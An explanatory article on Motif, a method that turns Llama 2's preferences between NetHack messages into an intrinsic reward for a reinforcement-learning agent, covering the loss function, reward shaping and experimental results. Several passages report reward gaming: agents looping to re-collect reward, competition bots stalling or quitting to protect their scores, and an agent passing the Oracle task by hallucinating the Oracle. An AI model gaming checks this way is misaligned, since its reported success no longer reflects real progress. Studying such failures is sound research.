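# Distilling Language-Model Preferences over Game Events into Intrinsic Rewards in NetHack

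## NetHack and why its rewards are hard to learn from

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to play NetHack, a text-based computer game that no learning agent has yet won, with rewards based on a language model's judgements. They showed Llama 2, a language model from Meta, pairs of the short messages that NetHack prints on the screen and asked which was the better sign of progress. They then trained a small neural network on the answers to give any message a score, and a separate agent learned to play using these scores as rewards. Two later methods, ONI and MaestroMotif, extend the idea.

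NetHack already keeps a running score, so the need for a language model isn't obvious. It comes from the way the game works.

### The game

NetHack came out in 1987. The player steers a hero through a dungeon of more than 50 levels, with the Amulet of Yendor at the bottom. According to *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020), winning requires the hero to fetch the amulet, climb back out, survive five extremely hard final levels and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this ascending. The program generates new levels for every game, so memorising a map doesn't help, and it hides whatever the hero can't see. Death is permanent, and a player whose hero dies starts again at the top of a different dungeon.

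The hero begins with a pet, such as a kitten or a little dog. The game controls the pet, which can kill monsters and pick up objects. The hero gets hungry and can starve. The hero can eat food supplies and monster corpses, though rotten or poisonous corpses can kill. Fighting raises the hero's experience level, a measure of strength, and monsters grow more dangerous with depth, so hurrying down the stairs with a weak hero is very risky.

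A few landmarks appear in every game, but their locations vary. One is the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels. To reach the Oracle, a player has to go down several staircases, often searching each level thoroughly, and the dungeon also has side branches.

NetHack describes events in a line of text at the top of the screen. Klissarov and colleagues report that about 10% to 20% of game screens include such a message. The event may be good (the hero has killed a monster), bad (the hero is starving) or unimportant (the hero has bumped into a wall).

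Successful expert games of NetHack usually last tens of thousands of turns, and the average winning run can take hundreds of thousands. *Dungeons and Data* (2022), a paper on a large collection of NetHack recordings, notes that winning even once can take a person years. Machines have done much worse, and *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) still calls completing the game a longstanding challenge.

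### How an agent learns, and from what

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (in NetHack, the visible map, the hero's statistics and the current message), takes an action, and gets a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to a choice of action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of

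$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a discount factor usually just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

The hard part is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions earned a reward. This is manageable when rewards come every few steps, but very hard when one comes after several thousand steps, most of them irrelevant. An agent that never finds a reward has nothing to learn from.

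Motif's agents learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected while limiting how much one update can change it. Klissarov and colleagues used an existing agent, CDGPT5, short for Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, the name of a team in the 2021 NetHack Challenge competition. Despite its name, CDGPT5 contains no language model. It is a fairly small neural network with a memory, and its inputs are the message, the hero's statistics and a picture of the screen cropped around the hero.

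*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that CDGPT5 reached a mean score of about 700 after less than a day of training on one consumer graphics card, compared with about 400 for the organisers' baseline. But it did badly with fragile starting characters such as the Tourist and the Healer, and it often got stuck in menus. The main point of comparison for Motif is a CDGPT5 agent that learns only from changes in the game score (the score-trained agent).

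The experiments use the NetHack Learning Environment (NLE), which Küttler and colleagues released in 2020. It runs the game with its rules unchanged, sends observations to the agent, and passes the agent's key presses to the game. It also defines tasks, each with its own rule for giving reward. Rewards defined by the task are called extrinsic. Klissarov and colleagues used five tasks, two of them harder versions of the original staircase task.

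| Task | What earns the reward | Reward in the 2020 suite | Reward in Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Any increase in the in-game score | The increase | The increase |
| Staircase | Getting down to level 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Staircase (level 3) | Entering level 3 | Not in the suite | 50 |
| Staircase (level 4) | Entering level 4 | Not in the suite | 50 |
| Oracle | Reaching the Oracle | 1000 | 50 |

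The smaller payments in Motif matter little, because the experimenters multiply the extrinsic reward by a coefficient of their own anyway.

Only the score task gives frequent rewards. The others give one reward or none, and they vary widely in difficulty. Küttler and colleagues trained agents with plain reinforcement learning for a billion steps, using four characters. On the basic staircase task, the agents succeeded in 50% to 80% of games and learned to kick in locked doors and search for hidden passages. They failed the Oracle task except in what Küttler and colleagues call "one lucky valkyrie episode".

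### What the score measures

Because NetHack gives an agent little else to learn from, the score is the natural reward to train on. Küttler and colleagues recommended it as the standard measure of performance because they thought winning was out of reach for the foreseeable future. They considered it a sensible proxy for incremental progress because points early in the game come mostly from killing monsters and going down levels. But they doubted that an agent trained to maximise the score would ever solve the game.

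The NetHack Challenge supplied better evidence for that doubt. Hambro and colleagues found an average score of 6.98 million in 20,000 winning games by human players, yet a player can win with only 12,200 points, and some experts deliberately win with as few as they can. Conversely, one in twenty of the champion program's Valkyries, a strong starting character, scored more than 30,000 without coming anywhere near the amulet. High scores generally go with good play, as the organisers say, but players with the same score may have made very different amounts of progress.

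Competition results are stronger evidence against the score. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. Nobody won a game, so the median decided the ranking, which gave entrants a strong reason to improve the results of their weakest characters. Some kept the hero on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters. That protected weak characters, but it probably also contributed to the very high rate of starvation, because a hero who doesn't explore runs out of food. Other programs quit once they had passed a certain score, and 46% of the games of the best neural-network entry ended that way. Quitting is weaker evidence against the score, because the evaluation had a time limit and long games used up time. Staying on the top levels is harder to explain that way. Hambro and colleagues concluded that many teams had optimised the score at the expense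 of getting down the dungeon, and they suggested that later contests might count achievements instead.

Human programmers wrote most of these strategies, knowing what they were giving up. A learning agent lacks that knowledge and has even less to steer it away from easy points. Researchers still use the score because they lack a better alternative. In 2026, Cupiał and colleagues trained language models with PPO on changes in the game score, but they also reported a separate measure of progress, based on records of human games, because score is "not always aligned with winning".

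### Paying for novelty

Another remedy for rare rewards is to add an intrinsic reward, one that doesn't come from the task itself. For years the usual choice was a novelty bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations it hasn't met before. In a small game, a program can count visits to each state and shrink the bonus as the count goes up. NetHack has far too many states for that, so researchers estimate novelty in other ways.

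Random network distillation (RND) is the most common novelty bonus. It trains one neural network to predict the output of another, whose random weights never change, for each observation the agent encounters. The bonus is the size of the prediction error, which is small for familiar observations and large for unfamiliar ones. In principle, these bonuses can guide the agent from one of the task's few rewards to the next.

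NovelD pays for crossing from familiar ground into unfamiliar ground. Mu, Zhong and colleagues, in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022), write it as

$$r_t = \max\bigl(N(s_t) - \alpha N(s_{t-1}),\, 0\bigr)\cdot \mathbb{1}\bigl[N_e(s_t) = 1\bigr]$$

Here $N(s_t)$ is the novelty of the state at step $t$ (in large games, the RND error) and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. $N_e$ counts visits to the state within the current game, so the second factor limits the reward to the first visit. The maximum with zero prevents a negative reward when the agent returns to familiar states.

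The third bonus, E3B, is more complex. It trains a model to predict which action led from one observation to the next, which pushes the model to encode what the agent can affect. It then rewards the agent for observations whose encodings differ from those earlier in the same game.

None of this has worked well in NetHack. When Küttler and colleagues used RND as the only reward, their agents made no significant progress through the dungeon, even when the dungeon was the same every time. Adding RND to the task's own reward raised the Valkyrie's success rate on the staircase task by about 16 percentage points, but lowered the Wizard's by about 13 and had no effect on the Oracle task. *BeBold* (2020), which uses the same clipped difference as NovelD, reports that a rival bonus called RIDE didn't work in NetHack, according to RIDE's inventors.

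Klissarov and colleagues later compared RND, NovelD and E3B, trying a range of bonus sizes for each. None did significantly better than the score-trained agent on the score task, and none made meaningful progress on the Oracle task. Their account of the level-4 staircase is not quite consistent. They report zero success for RND in the main text, but say in an appendix that some bonuses helped once the agent also received the task's reward.

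Küttler and colleagues had predicted this sort of trouble. NetHack builds a new dungeon for every game and contains hundreds of kinds of monster and object, so an agent constantly faces situations it has never seen. Novelty is therefore a poor guide to what is worth pursuing, since a dead-end corridor can be as novel as a staircase. The game's scale also rules out Go-Explore, the method that had done best on the hard Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, because it depends on returning to places the agent has already visited. Some novelty bonus might still work, but the ones that failed don't distinguish promising new things from the rest, which people can do before they start to play.

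### From human judges to language-model judges

One way to give an agent such knowledge is to get it from people. Researchers have trained agents on human feedback since at least the early 2000s, and a 2012 framework by Fürnkranz and colleagues allowed that feedback to be preferences instead of numbers. Preferences are easier to give because most people could say that opening a door is better than walking into a wall, even though few could say whether it is worth three points or seven.

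Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compare pieces of an agent's behaviour, a network learns a reward that fits their choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises it. According to Klissarov and colleagues, this led to strong play on Atari games and faster learning. The same method later drove much of the progress in chatbots. Human judgements are expensive, and by 2022 some chatbot developers had started to replace the human judges with language models.

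*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extended the substitution to agents that act step by step. Its language model gave feedback at the end of each episode, based on the full record of states and actions. That suits short tasks, but a NetHack game runs to tens of thousands of turns, far more text than the language models of 2023 could take in at once. A single judgment at the end would also not ease the credit assignment problem.

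Motif keeps the pairwise comparison but shows the language model only two messages, without a record of the game. A standard loss function from preference learning turns the model's choices into a reward. The method relies on the idea, which Klissarov and colleagues trace to Richard Sutton and John Schulman, that evaluating is often easier than generating. In *Motif*, a blog post from Mila, the Quebec research institute where several of them worked, they explain that the model only has to say whether an event is good or bad, without following every detail of the observations or actions. They also tried a language model as the player, and it made no progress, though they allow that much more work on the prompts might have helped. Judging that a newly opened door is more promising than solid stone is easier than reading a map made of symbols and choosing the right key thousands of times in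 a row.

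## How Motif turns game messages into a reward

Motif works in three phases. First, Llama 2, the annotator, labels pairs of messages from recorded games. Then a small network, the reward model, learns from those labels. Finally, a new agent learns to play using the reward model's output as a reward. Each phase ends before the next begins, so the annotator never labels messages from the new agent's games, and the reward model stays fixed while the agent learns.

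### The recorded games

To make the recordings, Klissarov and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train the CDGPT5 agent on the game score for a billion steps, saving 100 games after every 100 million steps. Repeating this with ten random seeds gave them about 10,000 games, played by agents ranging from those that had learned very little to those at the end of their training.

They kept about 10 million observations from these games, without the agents' actions or rewards. That makes the method easier to use elsewhere, because a video of someone playing a game shows what happened but not which keys the player pressed. They assume only that the recordings cover enough different events, not that the players are good. But the agents that produced these recordings needed a score to learn from, a weakness that ONI was later designed to remove.

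They then drew 500,000 random pairs of observations and used the same pairs in every experiment. Trying another prompt or a smaller annotator, for instance, changed only the labels.

In roughly 5% to 10% of the pairs, the two messages were identical, often because both were blank. If 80% to 90% of game screens have no message, two screens picked at random should both be blank at least 64% of the time. With at most 10% of pairs identical, blank messages can have made up at most about a third of the observations. The dataset therefore probably has a larger share of screens with text than an agent sees in ordinary play.

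### What the annotator read and wrote

The annotator was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Klissarov and colleagues did not train it further on NetHack, so they first tested its existing knowledge by asking about the game and its goal. Llama 2 gave a full and mostly accurate description, including the amulet and permanent death. FLAN-T5 XXL, an older and smaller language model, described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

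Chat models take a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. Klissarov and colleagues replaced Llama 2's default with their own, telling the model it is "a helpful and honest judge of good gameplaying and progress". They found that this wording kept the model focused on the messages, while with some other prompts it described interactions that weren't there.

The main prompt has several steps:

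1. The model writes down what it knows about NetHack and names the goal of the game.
2. It analyses what each message means, using only the text of the messages and its knowledge of the game.
3. It compares the two.
4. It declares which message is more likely to make some progress towards the goal, or that neither is.

Between the first two steps, the default prompt has one sentence of playing hints, which Klissarov and colleagues removed or changed in other experiments. Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers is called chain-of-thought prompting and often improves the answer. The model had only the two messages to go on, with no information about the hero's health, the depth of the level or what had happened a moment earlier.

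In one of the comparisons that Klissarov and colleagues print, Llama 2 compared "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." It first summarised the goal of the game, then wrote that the staircase suggested a way deeper into the dungeon, that the helm might help the hero in fights, and that the message about stone offered neither. It chose the first message.

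Klissarov and colleagues present this as an example of the model linking a staircase to future progress. But the staircase in the message leads up, away from the amulet, so that part of the reasoning is wrong. The label is still defensible because of the helm.

Something similar happens in the paper's other example, which compares a blank message with "It's solid stone." The model took the text to mean that the hero was standing on a stone floor, but the game prints it when the hero bumps into a wall. The model still answered, correctly, that neither message was better. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that the model can misread the game and still give a sensible label.

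A short program searched each of the model's responses for its declared choice, allowing for small variations in format. If the program found none, Klissarov and colleagues asked the model again, in the same conversation, which message was best. If that failed too, they dropped the pair. For most prompts, they got a usable answer about 90% of the time. They labelled pairs of identical messages "neither" without sending them to the model.

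They also kept randomness low by setting the language model's temperature to 0.1. The model picks each next word according to probabilities, and temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At 0.1, it nearly always picks the most likely word, so the same question would usually get the same label again.

Annotation takes a lot of compute. In the notes to their published code, Klissarov and colleagues estimate that the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 72 GPU-hours to label 100,000 pairs on an Nvidia V100, a graphics card that was already several years old in 2023. All 500,000 pairs would therefore take about 360 GPU-hours, or 2.6 GPU-seconds per pair. That is feasible once, but their training runs last two billion steps, and a query of that length at every step would take more than 160 GPU-years. A small network that imitates the annotator needs very little compute to run.

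In 2023, Klissarov and colleagues repeated the labelling with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Success on the level-3 staircase task rose with the size of the labelling model, and agents found the Oracle much more consistently with labels from the largest model.

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) later reran Motif's published code with the newer Llama 3.1 in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, the paper that introduced ONI. They saw no significant difference between the 8 and 70 billion parameter models on either the score task or the Oracle task. Size probably mattered for Llama 2 because its smaller versions judged NetHack messages poorly. The comparison covers only two tasks, both near the start of the game as these agents play it, so messages from deeper in the dungeon might still need a stronger annotator.

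### From labels to a reward model

The reward model is a small convolutional network that reads a message letter by letter and outputs one number. For simplicity, Klissarov and colleagues gave it only the message, though it could have used the whole observation, including the map and the hero's statistics.

The labels contain no numbers, so something has to connect the two. Motif uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. If $r_\phi(m)$ is the network's number for message $m$, with $\phi$ standing for the network's weights, the probability that the annotator prefers $m_1$ to $m_2$ is

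$$P(m_1 \succ m_2) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(m_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(m_1)} + e^{r_\phi(m_2)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two numbers. It is one half when they are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows.

Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the annotator's actual labels as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathbb{1}[y=1]\log P(m_1 \succ m_2) + \mathbb{1}[y=2]\log P(m_2 \succ m_1) + \mathbb{1}[y=\varnothing]\log\sqrt{P(m_1 \succ m_2)\,P(m_2 \succ m_1)}\Bigr]$$

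The preference label $y$ is 1 for the first message, 2 for the second, and $\varnothing$ for neither. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each pair contributes only one of the three terms. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all labelled pairs.

The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm of the number itself, so a tie counts as half a vote for each message. Zheng and colleagues point out that this is the same as training the network towards a target probability of one half.

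Suppose the network currently gives the first message 1.5 and the second −0.5. The gap is 2, and the probability that the annotator prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. The loss then depends on the label:

| Annotator's label | Loss with rewards 1.5 and −0.5 | Loss with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Second | 2.13 | 0.69 |
| Neither | 1.13 | 0.69 |

If the annotator chose the first message, the network has little left to learn from this pair. If it answered "neither", the loss is 1.13, and the minimum is 0.69, reached when both messages get the same number. Training would then pull the two numbers together. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.38 for a "neither" label, compared with 0.12 for a "first" label, which would widen the gap.

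Pairs of identical messages have no effect on the reward model's training. The network takes only the message as input, so it always gives both copies the same reward, which is already the best output for a tie. Labelling these pairs automatically just saves queries to the annotator. Only ties between different messages, such as the blank one and the one about stone, are useful for training. According to Klissarov and colleagues, letting the annotator decline to choose reduces noise from mistaken labels and helps to normalise the reward.

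The size of a gap depends on how consistent the labels are. Suppose that four pairs contain the same two messages, and the annotator chose the first message in three of them and neither in the other. If the tie counts as half a vote, the first message gets 3.5 votes out of 4. The loss is then lowest when the predicted probability of choosing the first message is 0.875, which corresponds to a gap of ln 7, or about 1.95.

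The reward model doesn't learn how much better one event is than another. If the annotator always prefers both finding a coin and reaching a new level to bumping into a wall, those comparisons alone can't rank the coin against the new level. Only comparisons between the two, or with other messages that beat one and lose to the other, can do that. When labels are unanimous, widening the gap between the two messages' rewards always lowers the loss a little further. In practice, the gap is limited by the length of training and by the network having to fit hundreds of thousands of other pairs with the same weights.

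Klissarov and colleagues trained on 80% of the labelled pairs and held back the other 20% to check the result. They stopped after ten passes through the data, around when the loss on the held-back pairs levelled off.

As a check on what it had learned, the network ranked messages it hadn't trained on. "The door opens." and "You descend the stairs." came near the top, along with messages about finding hidden passages and killing small monsters. Near the bottom were an error message for an unknown command, "You collapse under your load", and two messages about kicking at pets, a kitten and a little dog. Most of the ranking matches what a human player would expect.

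The ranking is also noisy. Klissarov and colleagues noticed that the annotator tended to prefer longer messages, which they thought might make the reward worse. One highly ranked message is about a guard walking somewhere and the hero meeting a wall. This isn't good news for the player, and the message may rank highly because it is long.

### From the reward model to the agent's reward

The raw scores are unsuitable as a reward for the agent. The Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between messages' scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave every probability unchanged. That shift could still greatly change what the agent learns. If every message gave a positive reward, the agent could accumulate reward by staying alive and doing nothing useful, whereas if every message gave a negative reward, it would do best to die quickly.

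Motif therefore changes the numbers in three ways. It normalises them by subtracting the mean $\mu$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which Zheng and colleagues specify as coming from the labelled dataset. It replaces every value below a threshold $\epsilon$ with zero. And it divides what remains by the cube of the episodic count $N(m)$, the number of times the message has appeared in the current game:

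$$\tilde r(m) = \frac{r_\phi(m) - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}\bigl[\tilde r(m) \ge \epsilon\bigr]\cdot\frac{\tilde r(m)}{N(m)^3}$$

Klissarov and colleagues set the threshold at the median of the rewards, so the lower half earns no reward. Continuing the example, suppose the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The raw rewards of 1.5 and −0.5 become 2 and −2. The agent gets 2 the first time it sees the better message and nothing for the worse one.

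The cut protects the agent from the errors of an imperfect annotator, but it also discards information. A reward model that ranks kicking the kitten near the bottom could in principle punish the agent for it. After the cut, kicking the kitten gets a reward of zero, like every other message in the lower half. Klissarov and colleagues accept this loss to reduce noise. Motif's agents therefore learn almost entirely from positive rewards. If the median is lower than the mean, messages between the two are an exception, because they pass the cut with a slightly negative value.

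Performance on the score task changed little over a wide range of thresholds. But many different ways of playing earn points, so this result doesn't show how much the threshold matters when the agent has to reach one particular goal.

The count matters much more. A message pays its full reward the first time it appears in a game, 1/8 of that the second time and 1/27 the third time. Even if the message came up forever, the total would be

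$$1 + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{27} + \frac{1}{64} + \dots \approx 1.20$$

times the first payment. All the repeats together add only a fifth of what the agent got the first time. This is close to the rule in NovelD, the novelty bonus that pays only for the first visit to a state in each game. Motif's version is slightly softer, and it counts messages instead of states.

Each distinct message has its own count, so even a small difference in wording starts a new count. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" are counted separately, as are messages about finding three and four pieces of gold. Killing ten newts therefore earns an agent little more than killing one, but killing one each of ten kinds of monster earns about ten times as much, if the reward model values the kills equally.

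Klissarov and colleagues varied the exponent on the count and found that performance held up across a wide range of values, not just with cubing. But with an exponent of zero, which gives the full reward every time, the agent got stuck in endless loops. They traced this to the annotator's preference for armour and weapons. Picking up better equipment is standard advice for human players, but the score task doesn't include the actions needed to use it, so without the count the agent keeps pursuing objects it can't use. For example, "You see here a runed dagger." is one of the highly ranked messages, and an agent could collect its reward repeatedly by stepping on and off the same square.

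The annotator judges messages as if a human were playing, with every key available, because neither the messages nor the prompt describes what this agent can do. The count doesn't correct this mistake, but it limits the effect, because the agent gains almost nothing by returning to the same dagger.

Zheng and colleagues found the same dependence with a different reward, which measures how similar a message's words are to those of a written goal. With the cubed count, this reward did nearly as well as Motif on several tasks. Without the count, the agents' success rate was zero on all three tasks the researchers tested.

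To test whether the count accounts for most of Motif's performance, Klissarov and colleagues trained agents with a version that skips the annotator and assigns a value of 1 to every message. This version, like other baselines, made no meaningful progress on the Oracle task. So the count is necessary, but on a hard task the agent also needs some indication of which messages are worth pursuing.

### Training the agent

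The agent is a fresh copy of CDGPT5, which learns with PPO from a weighted sum of the two kinds of reward:

$$r_{\text{effective}} = \alpha_1 r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2 r$$

Here $r$ is the extrinsic reward. In all the main experiments the intrinsic weight $\alpha_1$ is 0.1. The extrinsic weight $\alpha_2$ is also 0.1 on the score task, but it is 10 on the staircase and Oracle tasks, to give the agent a strong incentive to reach the goal. On those two tasks, the reward of 50 for reaching the goal is worth 500 after weighting, while a message with a normalised reward of 2 is worth 0.2. Reaching the goal once is therefore worth as much as 2,500 such messages, before discounting. The agent may still follow the intrinsic reward for most of a game.

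On the score task, Klissarov and colleagues tested several extrinsic weights and got the best results when the extrinsic and intrinsic weights were about equal. As the extrinsic weight grew, performance fell until the agent trained on both rewards scored no more than one trained on the score alone. The intrinsic reward then had too little weight to change what the agent did.

In some experiments, Klissarov and colleagues set $\alpha_2$ to zero, so that the agent learns only from the annotator's judgements. They report that in these runs the game continues after the hero reaches the goal and ends only when the hero dies. If the game stopped at the goal, the agent would lose all the intrinsic reward it could still have earned, and it would learn to avoid the goal.

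They also had to fix the environment, because in the standard NLE the agent has a key for eating but can't use it on most of the food it carries. They changed one key to make the agent eat a random item from its pack, so it has a way to avoid starvation.

Motif uses software that runs hundreds of games at once and processes about 20,000 steps per second on one graphics card and 20 processor cores. At that speed, two billion steps take a little over a day. The reward model must score every one of those steps, which is possible only because it is a small network.

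### How much data the reward model needs

Klissarov and colleagues also tested how much Motif depends on the recorded games. For each observation, they looked up the final score of the game it came from. Most games scored low, and a few scored very high because the hero was lucky with the dungeon. They then filtered the labelled pairs in two ways, retrained the reward model on the remaining pairs, and used it to train combined agents.

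The Motif paper reports a test of whether the recordings must come from good players, which removed every pair that included an observation from a game scoring above a set maximum. Performance dropped only slightly with maximums of 1300, 1000 and 700, but collapsed at 400. CDGPT5's average score in the NetHack Challenge was about 700.

The other cut tested whether the recordings need to be varied. Klissarov and colleagues removed the worst and best games, first 5% from each end, then 15%, 25% and 35%. Agents still performed well with 25% removed from each end but failed at 35%.

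Both cuts also shrink the dataset, which makes the results harder to interpret. A pair stays in the dataset only if both its observations do. Removing 25% from each end leaves half the observations and about a quarter of the pairs, or 125,000. Removing 35% from each end leaves 30% of the observations and 9% of the pairs, or 45,000. These estimates agree with the sizes that Klissarov and colleagues report, around 100,000 pairs where Motif still worked and a few tens of thousands where it failed.

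The failures could therefore come from too few pairs, too narrow a range of games, or both. An experiment that removed pairs at random would separate these causes, but Klissarov and colleagues don't report one. Their results do show that about 100,000 pairs can be enough even when they come only from mediocre games. In the notes to their code, they say they expect the smaller dataset to roughly reproduce most of their results with a fifth of the annotation.

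The mix of messages can matter as much as the number of pairs. Motif's recordings keep every repeat of a common message. Zheng and colleagues removed the repeats in the version of ONI that, like Motif, learns from pairs. The list levelled off at about 70,000 distinct messages and the agent failed to learn, while the same system with repeats learned normally. They suspect that without repeats, common messages appeared in too few labelled pairs for the reward model to score them reliably. Their main example is the blank message, which would be only one of the 70,000 in the list but appears on most of the agent's screens.

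The count should limit the direct damage, because an overvalued blank message gives almost no reward after the first few times. But ONI's version normalises rewards with a running average over the agent's own experience, which is mostly blank screens. A wrong score for the blank message could shift the zero point for every other message and push useful ones below the threshold. Motif takes its average from the labelled dataset, which probably contains fewer blanks, so it may be less affected.

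## What Motif gained over agents trained on the game score

The main experiments in the Motif paper compare agents that differ only in their reward. Each is a CDGPT5 agent trained with PPO on one of the five NLE tasks. Klissarov and colleagues trained some agents on the task's reward alone; on the score task, these are the score-trained agents. Others learned only from Motif's intrinsic reward, and the combined agents learned from both. To compare Motif with an older kind of intrinsic reward, they also trained agents on the task's reward plus the novelty bonus from random network distillation (RND).

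They repeated each run with ten random seeds and reported the average and the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much single runs differ. The standard error of the average is smaller, at the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$, or about a third of it. But the ten seeds don't measure how much the results depend on the dataset, because all the Motif runs use the same 500,000 pairs of messages and, for a given prompt and annotator, the same labels.

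### The score task

The intrinsic-only agent ended with a higher score than the score-trained agent, even though it never received the score as a reward. The combined agent learned faster than both and finished with a higher score. RND made almost no difference. Klissarov and colleagues believe this was the first time a deep reinforcement learning agent trained only on an intrinsic reward outperformed one trained on the environment's own reward, on a complex task where that reward is fairly frequent.

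An agent trained without the game score can outscore one trained on it because PPO only shifts the policy towards actions that have recently earned reward. An agent trained on the score can therefore settle on a way of playing that earns quick points and leads to an early death. A different reward can steer the agent past that, provided it still favours events that bring points later. With unlimited training and perfect exploration, the agent trained on the score would do at least as well.

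Motif's reward favours events that raise the score, partly because the prompt asks for them. Hints in the default prompt tell the annotator to prefer agents that maximise the score, and give killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs as examples. According to *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), the score early in the game depends mainly on factors such as killing monsters and the number of levels the agent explores. The annotator was therefore looking for nearly the same events that the score counts. Without the hints, the agent trained only on the intrinsic reward scored significantly lower but still did well, so the hints explain only part of the gain.

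In the sweep over extrinsic weights, giving the score too much weight cancelled this advantage. The best setting weights the two rewards equally, so a message with a normalised reward of 2 counts as much as two points of score. With an extrinsic weight of 1, the same message would count as only a fifth of a point, and the agent would have little incentive to seek it.

The size of the gain is harder to determine because Klissarov and colleagues plot the scores but don't print final averages. Their closest estimate is that Motif sometimes doubled the performance of the agents that produced the recordings. Those agents trained for one billion steps, half as many as the Motif agents, so some of the difference may come from longer training.

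The curves Klissarov and colleagues published with their code show average returns. A few lucky games can raise an average, so medians would have been a useful check.

Even a doubled score is low by NetHack's standards. CDGPT5 averaged about 700 in the competition, and twice that is about 1,400. NetHack classes a character with fewer than 2,000 points as a "Beginner", according to *Dungeons and Data*. In May 2023, four months before Motif, the best mean score for a neural network was 1,551, according to *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023). That was 29% more than CDGPT5 reached with a mixture of reinforcement learning and imitation of recorded games, which puts CDGPT5's score at about 1,200. The handwritten program that won the NetHack Challenge had a mean score nearly five times that of the best learned entry. These figures come from different set-ups and are only a rough guide to scale. Beating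 the score-trained agent shows that Motif's reward is easier to learn from than the score, but not that the agent plays NetHack well.

### The tasks with a single reward

The staircase and Oracle tasks are a harder test, because an agent trained on the task's reward gets nothing until the first time it succeeds. Klissarov and colleagues report the following:

| Task | Task reward only | Task reward plus RND | Combined agent |
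|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase (level 2) | Learned more slowly than Motif | Learned more slowly, but ended higher than Motif | Learned fastest |
| Staircase (level 3) | Zero success | Zero success | Significant progress |
| Staircase (level 4) | Zero success | Zero success | Significant progress |
| Oracle | No useful behaviour | No useful behaviour | About 30% success |

In the first two rows, an agent trained on the task's reward learns to find one staircase but learns nothing when it has to find two. An untrained agent sometimes stumbles down to level 2, and PPO can learn from those games. It almost never reaches level 3, so its games earn zero reward, and no action looks better than any other.

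Motif rewards the agent for events that happen long before it reaches its goal. The most highly ranked messages include "The door opens.", "You find a hidden passage." and "You descend the stairs." Each adds very little compared with the 500 for success, but the agent receives these rewards even in games that would otherwise give it none. The agent trained only on the intrinsic reward also made significant progress on levels 3 and 4, and adding the task's reward improved it further.

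On the easiest staircase task, Motif learned faster than RND but ended with a lower success rate. Klissarov and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that Motif keeps rewarding fights and objects unrelated to finding the nearest staircase, and each detour gives the hero another chance to die. If so, the effect should be largest on tasks like this one, where the goal is close and the task's own reward is easy to find, but they didn't test this.

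Klissarov and colleagues say that nobody had reported meaningful progress on the Oracle task without human demonstrations. The combined agent's 30% is a real success rate for the task as the NLE defines it, but it isn't evidence that the agent could reach the Oracle's level. The agent almost never went past the first level, and it succeeded by hallucinating the Oracle, which satisfies the task's check without travelling to her.

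### Did the language model's judgement matter?

A message-based reward could help for reasons unrelated to the annotator. Messages appear when something happens, and Motif mostly rewards the first appearance of each one, so it might simply act as a novelty bonus. The control that gives a reward of 1 for every message tests this.

Under this control, an error message or a kick at the kitten earns as much as killing a newt. The agent can therefore collect reward by finding as many different messages as possible, whether or not they relate to progress.

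Klissarov and colleagues ran the control on the score, level-4 staircase and Oracle tasks, alone and with the task's reward, alongside RND, NovelD and E3B. None of these methods was competitive with Motif. Some made progress on the staircase task, but only with the task's reward, which Motif didn't need.

They appear to have given the novelty bonuses a fair chance. For both NovelD and E3B, they tried six bonus weights from 0.0001 to 10, each with two values of a second setting. For RND, they tried six weights from 0.001 to 10. They kept the extrinsic weight for these methods at 1.0 on the score task, ten times the value they used for Motif, and Motif's own sweep suggests that too large an extrinsic weight can drown out an intrinsic reward. But the search included bonuses weighted ten times as heavily as the score, so the unequal extrinsic weights are unlikely to explain why the novelty bonuses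 failed.

They also considered imitating the recorded games from observations alone, but left this out because such methods typically do no better than the players they copy, and Motif did much better than the agents in the recordings. That argument is reasonable for the score task, but it means they didn't measure how much an agent could have learned from the recordings without an annotator.

A later comparison casts more doubt on the claim that Motif needs a language model. Zheng and colleagues tested a word-similarity reward that doesn't use one, and it nearly matched Motif. The reward depends on the angle between two sums of stored word vectors, one for the words in a message and one for the words in a written goal. The goal was the same sentence of hints that Motif's default prompt contains.

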